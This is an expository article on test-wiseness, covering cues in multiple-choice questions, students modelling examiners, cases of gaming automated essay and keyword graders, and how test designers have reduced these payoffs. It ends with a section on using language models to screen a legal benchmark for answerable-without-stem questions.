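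A predictable choice of topics is a flaw in the test as a whole, so it can't be seen in any single question. A student who exploits it knows the answers to the questions she gets right, so the usual cue tests would not detect her advantage. Like an idiosyncratic flaw, though, it stops helping her when another test emphasises different topics, even if both tests are called "mathematics".

### The dip after exam reform in England

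Ofqual, England's exams regulator, uses the term "sawtooth effect" for a drop in performance after an exam is reformed, followed by a recovery as teachers and students get used to the new exam. With repeated reforms, a graph of performance would look like the edge of a saw.

Students' grades hide most of this pattern. Under a policy called comparable outcomes, exam boards set grade boundaries so that a group of students gets roughly the same grades as earlier groups of similar ability. The policy protects the first students to sit a new exam. Suppose a pass normally requires 60 marks out of 100. If students score six marks lower because the exam is unfamiliar, the board can reduce the boundary to 54, and about the same share will pass. The board raises the boundary again as later students improve.

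Ofqual used such changes in grade boundaries to look for the effect in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16, and in the A-level courses that follow. In a 2016 study, it found that performance rose for roughly three years after a reform and then stabilised. A boundary can also move because one year's paper is harder than another's, so the trend in a single subject means little, but averaging over many subjects makes the common pattern easier to see.

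Students' knowledge of the subject probably did not collapse in the summer of the reform and return three years later. But the dip does not measure test-wiseness alone. Reforms often change the syllabus, and good lessons on new material take time to prepare. Teachers also start without past papers, marked scripts and examiners' reports. The recovery combines better teaching of the new content with a better idea of what earns marks, and we can't tell from the grade boundaries how much each contributed.

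What schools lost after a reform is more informative. The new exams covered the same broad subjects, usually came from the same few exam boards and asked for many of the same kinds of answer. Students had as much general experience of exams as before. If that experience had been enough, schools would have had little to relearn. The dip suggests that part of what schools knew about the old exam was specific to its questions and marking schemes.

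### Do the gains follow the flaws?

The table sets the evidence beside what the earlier and later tests had in common.

| Comparison | What the tests shared | What changed | Result on the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on named cues | The cues | The questions | Trained students score higher |
| Retaking the same form | Everything | Nothing | Gain of about 0.42 |
| Taking an alternate form | Content, format and maker | The questions | Gain of about 0.23 |
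| Coaching for the SAT | Content and format of the practice material | The questions | Gain of about 0.15 |
| Second test of the same subject | The subject, and sometimes the format | The maker, the emphasis and the style | Much of the gain missing |
| Reformed exam in England | The subject, and usually the exam boards | The syllabus and the style of question | A dip, then about three years of recovery |

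People keep less of their advantage as the tests have less in common. This is broadly what we would expect if transfer depended on shared flaws, but we would see much the same pattern if it depended on shared content or formats. These explanations are hard to separate because each step away from the original test changes several things at once. When a district changes publishers, for example, the tests lose the old publisher's habits, favourite topics and style of question.

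The training experiments come closest to isolating cues, because their questions can keep a cue while changing the facts. They support a narrow version of the prediction, that someone who knows a cue rule can use it on unfamiliar questions containing the same cue. They provide much less evidence about cues that participants weren't taught. Studies of whole exams show that gains can fail to carry over, but not that a lack of shared cues is the reason.

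One broad form of test-wiseness was not the main source of the gains in Koretz's school district. If teachers had trained third-graders in tricks that work on almost any multiple-choice test, the children should have kept their advantage on the older test, but most of it disappeared. This doesn't show that general tricks never transfer, since both publishers may have edited out the cues those tricks rely on. When two tests contain few flaws of any kind, we should expect little test-wiseness to carry over between them.

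A direct test would vary the subject and the cue separately. Researchers could let students practise on marked history exams in which the longest option is usually right, and then give them four new exams: history with and without the length cue, and biology with and without it. The students should improve on both exams that contain the cue if transfer depends on the cue, or on both history exams if it depends on the subject. A fifth exam, in which all the options are equally long but the correct ones are carefully hedged, would show whether any students had worked out why the long answers were right.

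The practice exams would have to be marked and returned so that students could learn from their marks. In the training experiments, an instructor told the students what to look for, so their success shows that people can apply a rule to new questions, but not that marks alone would have taught it to them. Schools preparing for a high-stakes test are closer to learning from marks alone. Nobody gives them a list of the test's weaknesses, but they have past papers, published results and several years to notice what earns marks.

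## Students who study the examiner

A student who studies past papers can also learn something about the person who set them. If she understands what that person wants, she can prepare for questions that no past paper contains. The 1965 outline of test-wiseness listed this skill, considering the test maker's intent, separately from using cues.

Suppose a history teacher thinks that most wars are about money. In her quizzes, the correct explanation of a war is usually the option that mentions trade, taxes or debt. One student learns the cue rule of picking that option when he is stuck. Another works out what the teacher believes. The final exam then asks for an essay on why the Roman Empire fell. The first student's rule is useless because an essay question has no options to pick from. The second student opens her essay with Rome's tax problems because she expects the teacher to like it.

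A student who explains the fall of Rome the way her examiner prefers may still be writing good history, since the evidence could lead her to the same view. To find out whether she is following the evidence or the examiner, one would have to give her the same question with a different examiner. If she would switch to opening with the barbarian invasions for a teacher who prefers military history, she is using a model of what the examiner wants.

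### Hints before a law exam

Miller and Parlett's *Up to the Mark* (1974), reviewed in Joughin's *The hidden curriculum revisited* (2010), described how final-year law students at the University of Edinburgh prepared for their exams. The class of 34 was in close contact with the staff, and 30 students took part in the study, which used interviews, questionnaires, observation and documents. Miller and Parlett used "cue" to mean a hint about the exam, such as a lecturer's remark that a topic is important, rather than a feature of a question.

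Five students were "cue-seekers", who approached lecturers to find out their interests and what was likely to come up. Eleven were "cue-conscious", who noticed hints but didn't seek them out. The other 14 were "cue-deaf" and simply worked hard. *Conditions Under Which Assessment Supports Students’ Learning* (Gibbs and Simpson, 2005) reprints some of the students' comments. One cue-seeker was "positive there is an examination game". This student looked for recurring themes in past papers, trusted the professor's word that the next exam would be much the same, and dropped a good part of the course. A cue-deaf student planned to "revise everything".

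Dropping topics resembles the reallocation that Koretz described in schools, except that these students did it for themselves. They still had to know the answers to the questions that came up. Learning a lecturer's preferences goes further, because a student can use them to decide how to answer as well as what to revise.

Cue-conscious students tended to get upper-second-class degrees, and cue-deaf students tended to get lower seconds, the class below. Gibbs and Simpson say that Miller and Parlett could predict good degrees "with great accuracy", but this doesn't show that noticing hints raised anyone's marks. A student who understands a course well is more likely to recognise a hint about it, and lecturers may talk more freely to students who are doing well.

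The sample was also very small. The 30 students came from one class at a selective university and were preparing for one unusually important exam. Even if they had been a random sample of all students, finding five cue-seekers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 34%. Joughin found no replication of the study. He also complains that later authors cite it as evidence that students tend to seek or notice hints, when the largest group did neither. This is a little harsh, since 16 of the 30 did one or the other, but such a narrow majority can't support a general claim about students.

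Gibbs and Simpson also quote an oceanography student who tried to understand the subject and failed the exam. On the second attempt, the student concentrated on passing and scored 96%, but still didn't understand the subject. Some of that improvement may have come from sitting the exam twice, and we can't tell from one student's story how often this happens.

### Working out how a personality test is scored

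A personality questionnaire has no correct answers. The statements that measure one trait are often scattered through the questionnaire, and the scorer adds up the responses to them, counting some in reverse. For example, agreeing with "I enjoy parties" and disagreeing with "I prefer to spend evenings alone" might both add to a score for sociability. Someone who wants to raise that score has to work out which statements count toward it and in which direction.

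Stricker (1967), in *"Test-Wiseness" on Personality Scales*, a report for the testing organisation ETS, measured several abilities that might contribute to test-wiseness. Participants estimated how many people would agree with each statement and how desirable agreement would seem. They also tried to identify statements that measured the same factor and to say how each was scored. Finally, they were told to make a good or bad impression on standard questionnaires, to test how far they could shift their scores.

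These abilities generally did not correlate with one another, so a person who could tell which statements belonged together was not reliably better at faking a good impression. The measures also generally did not correlate with tests of ability, so intelligence alone poorly explains who can work out what a questionnaire measures. Unreliable measures could have hidden some correlations, as they can with short tests of cue use.

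The measures did correlate consistently with scales of social desirability, which measure a habit of giving answers that other people approve of. Perhaps people who know which answers look good tend to give them without being asked, although a correlation can't establish that. The instruction to make a good impression also made the task easier by telling participants what to aim for, which a student or job applicant often has to find out.

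### Job candidates who guess the criteria

Employers often don't tell candidates what they are rating. An interviewer might ask what a candidate would do if a colleague's mistake was about to delay an order, and rate the answer for cooperation. A candidate who guesses this will talk about helping the colleague. Another may think the question is about decisiveness and talk about taking over the work. Speer, Christiansen and colleagues (2014), in *Establishing the Cross-Situational Convergence of the Ability to Identify Criteria*, define this ability as how accurately applicants perceive what success requires when someone is evaluating them. Researchers usually measure it by asking candidates what they thought the assessors were looking for and comparing their guesses with the real criteria.

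This ability seems to carry over between different procedures. *Candidates’ ability to identify criteria in nontransparent selection procedures* compared a structured interview with an assessment centre, where candidates do simulated work tasks such as group discussions. People who were better at identifying the criteria in one procedure performed better in the other, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. A rule for answering interview questions would be little help in a group discussion, so this is better evidence for a general skill than most research on multiple-choice cues. Leugnerova (2016) also found some support among real applicants. In one of two field studies, the ability had a positive effect on overall assessment-centre ratings among 46 people.

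The ability to identify the criteria also predicts performance at work. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2015), in *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?*, studied 97 people who took a mock interview as practice for future applications. This ability helped predict how well they did their jobs, and it helped explain why situational interviews predict job performance. Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, argue that it contributes to the validity of selection procedures more broadly.

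A likely reason is that most jobs involve working out what somebody wants. A new shop assistant has to learn whether her manager cares more about speed or tidy records, and a consultant has to find out what a client means by "a short report". A candidate's success in reading the interviewer therefore gives an employer useful evidence of how well they will do this at work.

Whether a candidate's skill at working out what an interviewer is rating causes error depends on the employer's purpose. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, telling candidates the criteria makes ratings of each quality more accurate but predicts job performance less well. An interviewer who wants to measure only cooperation should therefore tell candidates that she is rating it, while one who wants to predict success at work may do better not to. A chemistry exam, by contrast,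 is supposed to measure what students know about chemistry, and insight into the examiner doesn't help them predict a reaction.

Another, less flattering explanation for the link with job performance is that researchers often measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor is another assessor. Someone who reads interviewers well may also read her boss well and get better ratings than her work deserves. Comparing the ability with results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as error rates, would help separate the two explanations. Under either one, the ability helps people with an assessor they have not met before.

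### Length, pet hates and stock phrases in essays

Essay markers usually have written criteria, but students can also learn from how markers apply them. For Bloxham's *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, 25 tutors from three universities thought aloud while marking assignments. They made little use of codified standards, and some reacted to surface features of the writing. One said that the way students started certain sentences "drives me crazy". A student who learns this about her tutor can avoid those openings without improving her argument, but this gives her no advantage with a tutor who doesn't mind them.

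Longer essays also tend to get higher marks when students write under time pressure, a pattern Perelman examines in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. Length is a harder case than a pet hate because it is partly legitimate evidence. A student who knows more usually has more to write. But length brings unearned marks when a student with nothing to add pads her essay and the marker doesn't notice.

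Students can also prepare much of an essay before they see the question. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More E-Rater Notes*, a test-preparation blog post, describes teachers who assume that almost any topic allows an argument about health. These teachers give students an opening sentence about improving physical condition, with a gap for the subject. A student could fill the gap with "living in the countryside" or "working from home" and continue with memorised sentences.

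Memorised essay frames don't always fool human markers. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* quotes a report on essays for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. The raters often found these frames, known as "shell text", in essays by test takers from China, and complained that the essays lacked ideas. A blogger selected the quoted passages, so they show that the practice exists but not how many marks it earns.

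### Essays written to fool a program

ETS has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. Such a program measures features that tend to go with good writing and combines them into a score, but it can't judge an argument as a careful reader would. A writer who produces those features without writing well will therefore get too high a score.

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to exploit this weakness. They explained in detail how e-rater worked and asked the experts to write GRE essays that it would score too high or too low. They then compared e-rater's scores with those of two trained human readers. The experts were more successful at getting scores that were too high, for example by repeating text. The study concluded that e-rater could fail if it were the only scorer on an important test.

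The study shows that knowing how a grader works can be enough to invent an answer it wasn't built to handle. It doesn't show that ordinary students could work out the program's weaknesses from their marks, because these writers were given an examiner model.

The computer program BABEL generates incoherent prose containing features that essay-scoring programs reward. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman reports that it could get high scores from several of these programs. They therefore shared a weakness, possibly because their developers had the same target. Perelman notes that advocates of automated scoring first defended it by showing how closely it reproduced human scores. Two programs that learn to imitate human markers may both come to rely on length or unusual vocabulary, because both features go with high marks in ordinary essays. However, candidates can't run BABEL in an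 exam room, so its scores don't measure how much students gain by writing this way themselves.

Some evidence from real exams also suggests this. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) found that e-rater's average scores differed notably from human raters' for certain demographic groups on the GRE. Perelman, as quoted by TOEFL Resources, says that e-rater scored test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did on one of the two GRE essays. Shell text could explain part of that gap, if e-rater credits it and human raters don't. But e-rater may also give less weight to language errors, or human raters may be too harsh on an unfamiliar style.

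ETS responded by changing both the program and how it was used. Powers and colleagues reported in 2014 that later versions of e-rater flag essays with the kind of repetition the experts had used and send them to human raters. In 2018, other ETS researchers described an "advisory" that identifies essays produced by BABEL. Wendler and Bridgeman explain in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (2014) that the GRE also uses automated scoring alongside human raters. A flag for repetition removes one trick, but a writer who understands why repetition worked can look for another way to write a long, fluent essay without having much to say.

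*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version of the program, which uses a small set of features and can apply a single scoring model to every essay question on a test. This makes scoring more consistent and easier to explain. It may also have made the program's preferences easier to learn, because a student who discovers what earns marks on one question can use it on the next.

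### The keyword program

Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* retells a 2020 case, reported by The Verge, involving Edgenuity, a company whose online courses were used in more than 20,000 American schools. A boy named Lazare got 50 out of 100 on his first short-answer homework. His mother, Simmons, looked at the correct answers, which the program revealed at the end, and suspected that it was searching for keywords. Lazare began writing two long sentences followed by a list of any words that seemed relevant. For a question about Constantinople's advantages, his list included "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India".

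Simmons said he then scored 100% on every assignment and had gone "from an F to an A+ without learning a thing", The Independent reported. According to a passage from the company's website that a reader quoted on Techdirt, answers to some questions received full marks if they contained at least one keyword and no marks if they contained none, while answers to other questions received a percentage based on how many keywords appeared.

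A long list works well under the first rule because wrong words apparently lose no marks. Suppose each word has a one-in-five chance of being a keyword, independently of the others. A student who writes one word has a 20% chance of full marks. With six words, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, and with ten it is about 89%. Partial knowledge still helps, because a student who knows that Constantinople was a trading city can write a better list than one who has never heard of it.

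Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that other students found they could get full marks by pasting the question into the answer box. Anyone who understood the keyword rule could have predicted this, since a question often contains the words a good answer would use. These accounts come from students and parents who chose to speak to reporters, and short answers were only a small part of the coursework. The accounts show that the trick worked, but not how many students used it or how much it changed their final grades.

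### When a model of the examiner is worth the effort

Lazare didn't need to understand the program because he could follow his mother's rule of two sentences and a list. If the company had started rejecting lists, her understanding of the program would have become useful again, because she could have told him to put the same words into vague sentences.

A student's mental model of her tutor is more useful when the tutor has many related preferences. If she realises that he values independent judgement, she can expect him to dislike long quotations and welcome challenges to the textbook, and she may also guess how to approach a presentation or an oral exam.

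It also matters whether the student knows who will mark her work. Suppose she needs three marked essays to learn a tutor's tastes, and knowing them adds four marks to each later essay she writes for him. She gains 28 marks if he marks ten of her essays, but nothing if five tutors with different tastes mark two each. The Edinburgh law students had a small staff whom they could approach in person. A candidate with an anonymous marker can only study the habits that markers have in common.

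Feedback makes an examiner's habits easier to find. A student who sees only a mark of 62 can't tell whether she lost marks for her argument, the length of her answer or her opening sentence. A comment or a model answer narrows the possibilities. Simmons worked out the keyword rule after seeing the correct answers.

Research on job candidates suggests that people can work out what an assessor wants with little or no feedback. Applicants seldom find out how an interviewer rated each answer, yet some identify the criteria during the interview itself. They may be relying on what earlier teachers, managers and interviewers wanted. A model of the examiner can therefore be useful from the first meeting, but errors in it do more harm than a wrong rule about cues in the questions, which loses marks only where the cue appears. A candidate who misjudges what the interviewer values may give the wrong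 emphasis to every answer.

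## How test designers reduced the payoff, and what their repairs cost

A test designer can reduce the payoff from test-wiseness, (1 − *K*) × *P* × (*V* − 1/*N*), by making cues rarer, which lowers *P*, or less reliable, which lowers *V*. The formula assumes that students use every cue, so she can also reduce the actual payoff by making cues harder to spot. Designers have tried all three approaches. Most of their repairs helped somewhat, but nearly all had drawbacks, and one of the most popular gave students a new cue.

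### Writing rules

In 1989, Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing condensed the advice in 46 textbooks and other sources into 43 rules for writing multiple-choice questions. They and a colleague cut the list to 31 in 2002. Several rules, such as keeping options about the same length and making every distractor plausible, target cues that recur across exams. A writer who follows them lowers *P*. But many of the rules rest on agreement among textbook authors rather than experiments, so some could be wrong.

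The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps run the licensing exams for American doctors, divides flaws into two groups in its guide for question writers. Test-wiseness flaws let some students answer through test-taking skill alone. Flaws of "irrelevant difficulty", such as a confusing negative stem, make a question hard for reasons unrelated to the knowledge being tested. Only test-wiseness flaws add cues, but irrelevant difficulty can make cues more valuable, because a student who can't understand a question has to guess even if she knows the subject. This raises 1 − *K* in the formula.

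### A Spanish exam and a medical college

New doctors in Spain take a national exam that largely decides which specialty and hospital they can choose, because it counts for 90% of their ranking score. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* (Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues, 2016) used the NBME's two groups of flaws to assess the exams from 2009 to 2013. Five doctors with experience writing exam questions checked 1,143 five-option questions for 18 kinds of flaw.

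The share of questions with a test-wiseness flaw fell from 30% in 2009 to 20% in 2012 and 2013, with the largest drop between 2010 and 2011. Long or unusually detailed keys became less common, and the share of questions with options that didn't match one another in form fell from 10% to 4%. Implausible distractors still appeared in 10–15% of questions each year, and if anything their share was rising. Editors can quickly even out the length of the options, but to replace an implausible distractor, they have to think of another mistake a doctor might make.

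The share of questions with irrelevant difficulty stayed at about 60% throughout. Most of these questions had an unfocused stem, which made no sense until the candidate had read all the options. Such questions take longer to answer, and Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues report that the organisers had cut the exam from 250 questions to 225 in 2009 because the questions had become harder. A shorter exam covers less medicine, so these flaws reduce the exam's value even though they don't hint at the answers.

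The researchers neither caused the improvement nor observed how it happened, but they think the organisers probably began selecting questions more carefully. They also suggest using fewer options, so that writers don't have to invent weak distractors. Dropping an absurd fifth option raises the chance of a correct blind guess from 20% to 25%. Students who could spot the absurd option already had a 25% chance, so the change gives everyone else the same odds.

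The second case comes from Islamic International Medical College in Rawalpindi, which switched to questions with a single best answer in 2009. In *Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement of the quality*, Khan, Danish and colleagues (2013) counted flaws in the questions that teachers submitted for the final exams over three years.

| Year | Questions submitted | With test-wiseness flaws | With irrelevant difficulty |
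|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 850 | 180 (21%) | 340 (40%) |
| 2010 | 1,500 | 165 (11%) | 330 (22%) |
| 2011 | 2,150 | 155 (7%) | 243 (11%) |

Khan and colleagues credit practice and feedback for the drop in the percentage of questions with test-wiseness flaws. The teachers had already received training before the 2009 exams, so training alone evidently hadn't been enough. But the number of questions with these flaws hardly changed. The percentage fell mainly because teachers submitted many more questions, for one class in 2009, two in 2010 and three in 2011. The new classes probably brought in new subjects and new writers, who may have been more careful from the start. The study also had no comparison college.

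Both studies counted opportunities to use cues, not the marks students gained from them. Khan and colleagues examined the questions before the college's assessment committee corrected them, so students may never have seen many of the flaws. In Spain, a fall from 30% to 20% means about 22 fewer flawed questions on a 225-question exam. A candidate who knew 60% of the answers would have needed help on about nine of those. We can't tell how many marks she lost, because the researchers had no data on individual candidates' answers. In the Adelaide experiment with paired questions, students gained only about 11% of the marks they could have gained from long correct answers, so her loss could have been very small.

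### Where to put the right answer

If question writers favour one position for the correct answer, students have a cue on every multiple-choice question. In *Guess Where* (2003), Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel found that people who write a single question favour middle positions for the correct answer by up to three or four to one. Suppose a teacher writes four-option questions and uses each middle position three times as often as each outer one. Option B is then correct 37.5% of the time. A student who knows 60% of the answers and always chooses B on the rest gains 0.4 × 1 × 0.125 = 0.05 over random guessing, or five marks on a 100-question exam. That is slightly more than the 4.4 marks in the first example of the payoff formula, where the cue was right far more often but appeared on only a fifth of the questions.

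Students can benefit from this bias without noticing it, because people also prefer the middle when they guess. On a typical four-option test, about 55% of the wrong answers students choose are in the two middle positions. Attali and Bar-Hillel found that questions with the correct answer in the middle are easier and are worse at separating strong students from weak ones.

The usual repair is to balance the answer key, so that the correct answer appears in each position about equally often. Of the 46 sources that Haladyna and Downing surveyed, 38 discussed this practice and 37 recommended it. In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) showed that this advice was a mistake. They describe the formerly secret rules of the institute that produces Israel's university entrance test. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each position had to be correct between four and nine times. No position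 could be correct more than three times in a row, and each had to be correct at least once in any stretch of about a dozen questions.

When a key is balanced, a student can use the answers she knows to narrow down the ones she doesn't. Suppose a section has 20 four-option questions, and each position is correct exactly five times. A student knows 16 answers, of which five are A, four are B, five are C and two are D. The remaining four answers must be one B and three Ds. If she answers D to all four, she gets three right, compared with one on average from blind guessing.

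Real keys are not perfectly balanced, but the same reasoning still helps. Test takers using what Bar-Hillel and Attali call the "Underdog" strategy answer every question they can, then choose their least-used answer position for all the rest. Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 10,000 test takers at each of nine levels of knowledge on ten published SATs. The table shows some of the results for the verbal questions, where a blind guess has a 20% chance of being right.

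| Answers the student knows | Chance that an Underdog guess is right | Gain in SAT points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 13 |
| 70% | 28% | 16 |
| 50% | 26% | 14 |
| 30% | 23% | 14 |
| 10% | 21% | 10 |

Unlike most cues, this one becomes more valid as the student learns more, because she knows more of the answer positions already used. But she also has fewer questions left to guess. These effects roughly cancel, so strong and weak students gain similar amounts. The gain is larger than the 8 points that Powers and Rock estimated for commercial coaching on the verbal section.

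Bar-Hillel and Attali had worked out the SAT's policy from its published answers. Among 1,280 questions, they found no run of more than three answers in the same position, whereas a random key would have produced about seven such runs. This fits the earlier definition of an examiner model, since they inferred a hidden rule from the answers and then derived a strategy that no past paper taught. They found no sign that coaching courses or guidebooks had done the same. One colleague, later a professor of mathematics, told them he had used a version of the strategy when he got a perfect score.

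With a random key, each option on the next question has a 1/*N* chance of being correct, whatever a student knows about the other answers, so *V* = 1/*N* for every rule based on position. Designers can announce that a key is random without helping anyone, but they have to keep a balancing policy secret. The Israeli institute switched to random keys in 1999 as a result of this research. The main worry about random keys is that a long run of the same letter might scare students away from right answers, but Bar-Hillel and Attali found that this hardly ever happens.

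Designers also have to shuffle the distractors. In *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items*, Lions, Monsalve and colleagues (2021) examined 8,800 five-option questions from Chile's university admission exams. The most tempting distractor was most often at C, and distractors that hardly anyone chose were most often at E. Writers probably list distractors in the order they think of them and run out of good ones. If an editor moves only the correct answer, this pattern remains and could help a student judge which options to take seriously. The researchers did not measure whether students used it.

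### Penalties for wrong guesses

Many exams have subtracted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. The SAT used to take off a quarter of a mark on five-option questions, and Spain's medical exam did the same. This standard correction makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. It does not remove the payoff from a cue. If a cue points to the key with probability *V*, following it is worth

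*V* − (1 − *V*)/(*N* − 1) = (*V* − 1/*N*) × *N*/(*N* − 1).

With the penalty, a cue that is right 80% of the time on four-option questions is therefore worth 0.73 of a mark more than leaving the question blank. Without the penalty, it is worth 0.55 of a mark more than a blind guess. The penalty raises the value of knowing the answer in the same proportion, from three-quarters of a mark more than a blind guess to a full mark more, so the cue is worth as much as before relative to real knowledge.

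A penalty also creates a new way for students with equal knowledge to get different scores. A guess is worth 1/9 of a mark on average to someone who can rule out one of four options, so a cautious student who leaves 20 such questions blank can expect to score about 2.2 marks less than a classmate who guesses. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, argue that counting right answers is better. Designers can then tell everyone to answer every question, which removes the advantage of knowing when to guess. However, this makes scores depend more on luck. A student who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions will get ten right on average, but could easily get seven or thirteen.

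### Showing one option at a time

Many cues work only if students can compare the options. A computer can prevent this by showing the options one at a time and asking whether each is correct, without letting the student go back. The question ends when she accepts any option or rejects the correct one, so she often doesn't see them all. The cues remain in the question but are harder to use.

Willing (2013), in *Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice*, tested showing answer options one at a time, using 24 questions and 181 psychology students. Some students took versions without cues to the answer, some took versions with deliberate cues, and some took the versions with cues after an explanation of them. Within each group, half saw the options together and half one at a time. The cues raised scores in both formats, but by considerably less when students saw one option at a time.

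Willing then used a real test from a German medical journal. Doctors can earn training credits by reading an article and answering ten questions about it. The article was about upper abdominal pain, and eight of the ten questions contained usable cues. Of the nearly 24,000 doctors who had taken the test, 83.3% had answered every question correctly. In three experiments with a total of 240 people, including 106 medical students and doctors, showing the options one at a time reduced the benefit of the cues, as it had before.

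The new format did not stop all use of cues. Willing points out that a student sometimes sees every option before the question ends. Some cues also need only one option. A student can notice that "condor" can't follow "an", or become suspicious of a statement containing "always".

The test also took 21% to 30% less time, as Willing had expected, because students saw fewer options. But the questions became harder, and the order of the options began to matter. A student who sees a tempting distractor before the key may accept it and lose a mark that an equally knowledgeable student would get by seeing the key first. Willing confirmed this with a political knowledge test taken by 4,490 people, in which questions were harder when the key came later or the strongest distractor came before it. People also preferred the ordinary format.

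On the political knowledge test, the new format was about as reliable and valid as the ordinary one. For example, its scores correlated at 0.56 with another set of political questions, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary format. If cues had been distorting scores, reducing their effect should have made the scores a better measure of knowledge. But the test was carefully constructed, so it may have had few cues to suppress. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the new format would improve a badly constructed test.

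### Written answers and adaptive tests

Written answers remove the options and every cue they contain. Test-wise students had an advantage on Rowley's multiple-choice vocabulary questions, which suggests that removing those cues can matter. But someone then has to read the answers, which takes longer than scanning an answer sheet, and students can start learning what the reader likes. If a program grades the answers by searching for keywords, it can be far easier to exploit than a decent multiple-choice question, as the Edgenuity case showed.

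An adaptive test chooses each question based on the student's previous answers. The Underdog strategy is no use if she can't return to skipped questions. But she might deliberately miss early questions so that the computer gives her easier ones. In *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, Gershon and Bergstrom (1995) considered the best case for this trick, a 30-question test that lets students change their answers at the end. A student gets every question wrong, receives very easy questions as a result, and then goes back to correct all her answers.

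She gains almost nothing because the scoring takes difficulty into account, so thirty right answers to easy questions show only that she can answer easy questions. Able students always lose by doing this, and weaker students can gain at most 0.2 logits (a unit of ability on such tests), which is equivalent to raising a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to about 55%. A single slip while correcting her answers usually leaves her worse off than if she had answered honestly. An adaptive test still needs well-written questions, though, because a correct option that is longer than the others is as easy to spot on a screen as on paper.

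### Dropping a format or letting everyone practise

Test makers have also withdrawn formats that were easy to coach. ETS added an analytical section to the GRE in 1977. Two of its question types, "analysis of explanations" and "logical diagrams", came with complicated directions that few candidates had seen before. Spencer Swinton and Donald Powers found that short preparation could raise scores on them, and ETS withdrew both in 1981.

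When designers withdraw a format, students lose the whole advantage of having practised it. But the designers also lose whatever the format measured well, and scores from before and after the change become harder to compare. The replacement may be coachable too, and nobody will know how coachable until students have had time to prepare for it.

Test designers can instead keep the format and make sure that everyone knows it. From 1926 to 1944, SAT candidates had to work through a practice booklet before the exam. The College Board, which owns the SAT, now offers free practice tests online. Gains from retaking ability tests tend to level off after the third sitting, so a few practice tests may give students most of the benefit. However, free materials do not guarantee that every student benefits, because students need time to use them, and the compulsory booklet reached candidates who would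 never have looked for one.

Equal familiarity with tests removes the advantage that one student has over another of equal knowledge, but the flaw in the questions remains. If everyone learns to choose the longest option, weak students still gain more marks than strong ones, and the exam separates them less well. Practice therefore helps with confusion about directions or timing, which can hide what students know, but it does little to fix cues.

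### Taking away the question

A designer can look for cues by hiding the stem and asking people to choose an answer. If they do much better than chance, something in the options is helping them. WGU Labs, an affiliate of Western Governors University, tried this with three-option questions written by an AI system. Twelve technology students each answered 20 questions about nursing or elementary education, half of them without the stem. They got 67.1% right overall, about twice the 33.3% expected by chance, and did about as well without the stem as with it.

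One of the easiest questions to guess was about the belief that nursing ability can improve with effort and feedback. Its options were "fixed mindset", "growth mindset" and "reflective practice". The first two form an obvious pair, so a student can ignore the third. Each distractor was reasonable by itself, and the cue appeared only when the options were seen together, so WGU Labs is considering rules for whole sets of options.

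The study was a small trial with no test of statistical significance. Some participants rated their knowledge of the subject fairly highly, up to 8 out of 10 in education. A person who knows something about teaching may recognise good advice without seeing the question, through knowledge rather than test-wiseness. The method also misses cues that depend on the stem, such as grammatical clues and repeated words.

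Checking individual questions would take many more people. Suppose ten people who know nothing about the subject answer each three-option question without seeing its stem, and the designer rejects any question that at least seven get right. She would wrongly reject about 2% of sound questions, but catch only 56% of those that people can guess correctly two-thirds of the time. For a bank of 1,000 questions, she would have to collect 10,000 answers.

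### Repairing a legal benchmark

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so they seem well suited to this kind of screening. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried it on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine uses to test candidates for its appellate courts. Simple cue rules helped little. Always choosing the longest option, for example, scored 27.8%, compared with 25% by chance. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored 38.3% when it saw only the options.

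Many distractors didn't sound like real law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the correct answer is to carry out "minor everyday transactions". One distractor has "various everyday transactions", which is not a legal phrase. Someone who knows Ukraine's civil code could reject it without reading the question. Blind accuracy on this exam therefore reflects some real legal knowledge as well as the use of cues.

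Ovcharov first tried to fix the exam by removing questions. Haiku answered each question eight times without the stem, with the options in a new random order each time. Ovcharov discarded the questions it got right five or more times, which left 8,128, about two-thirds of the original set. Haiku scored only 20.4% on these, but OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, also without the stems. The filter removed the weaknesses that Haiku could exploit but left many that a stronger model could. Similarly, a human reviewer can remove only the cues she notices.

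A set of Swiss law exams didn't have this problem. Its questions list several statements in the stem and offer options such as "i and iii". Those options mean nothing by themselves, and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8% without the stem. But with this format, a student who is wrong about one statement can lose the whole mark even if she understands the others.

Ovcharov also replaced the distractors in the Ukrainian exam with correct answers to other questions, matched for legal field, type and length, so that every option was real law. On 197 questions, Sonnet's blind accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. When it could see the questions, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 74.6%.

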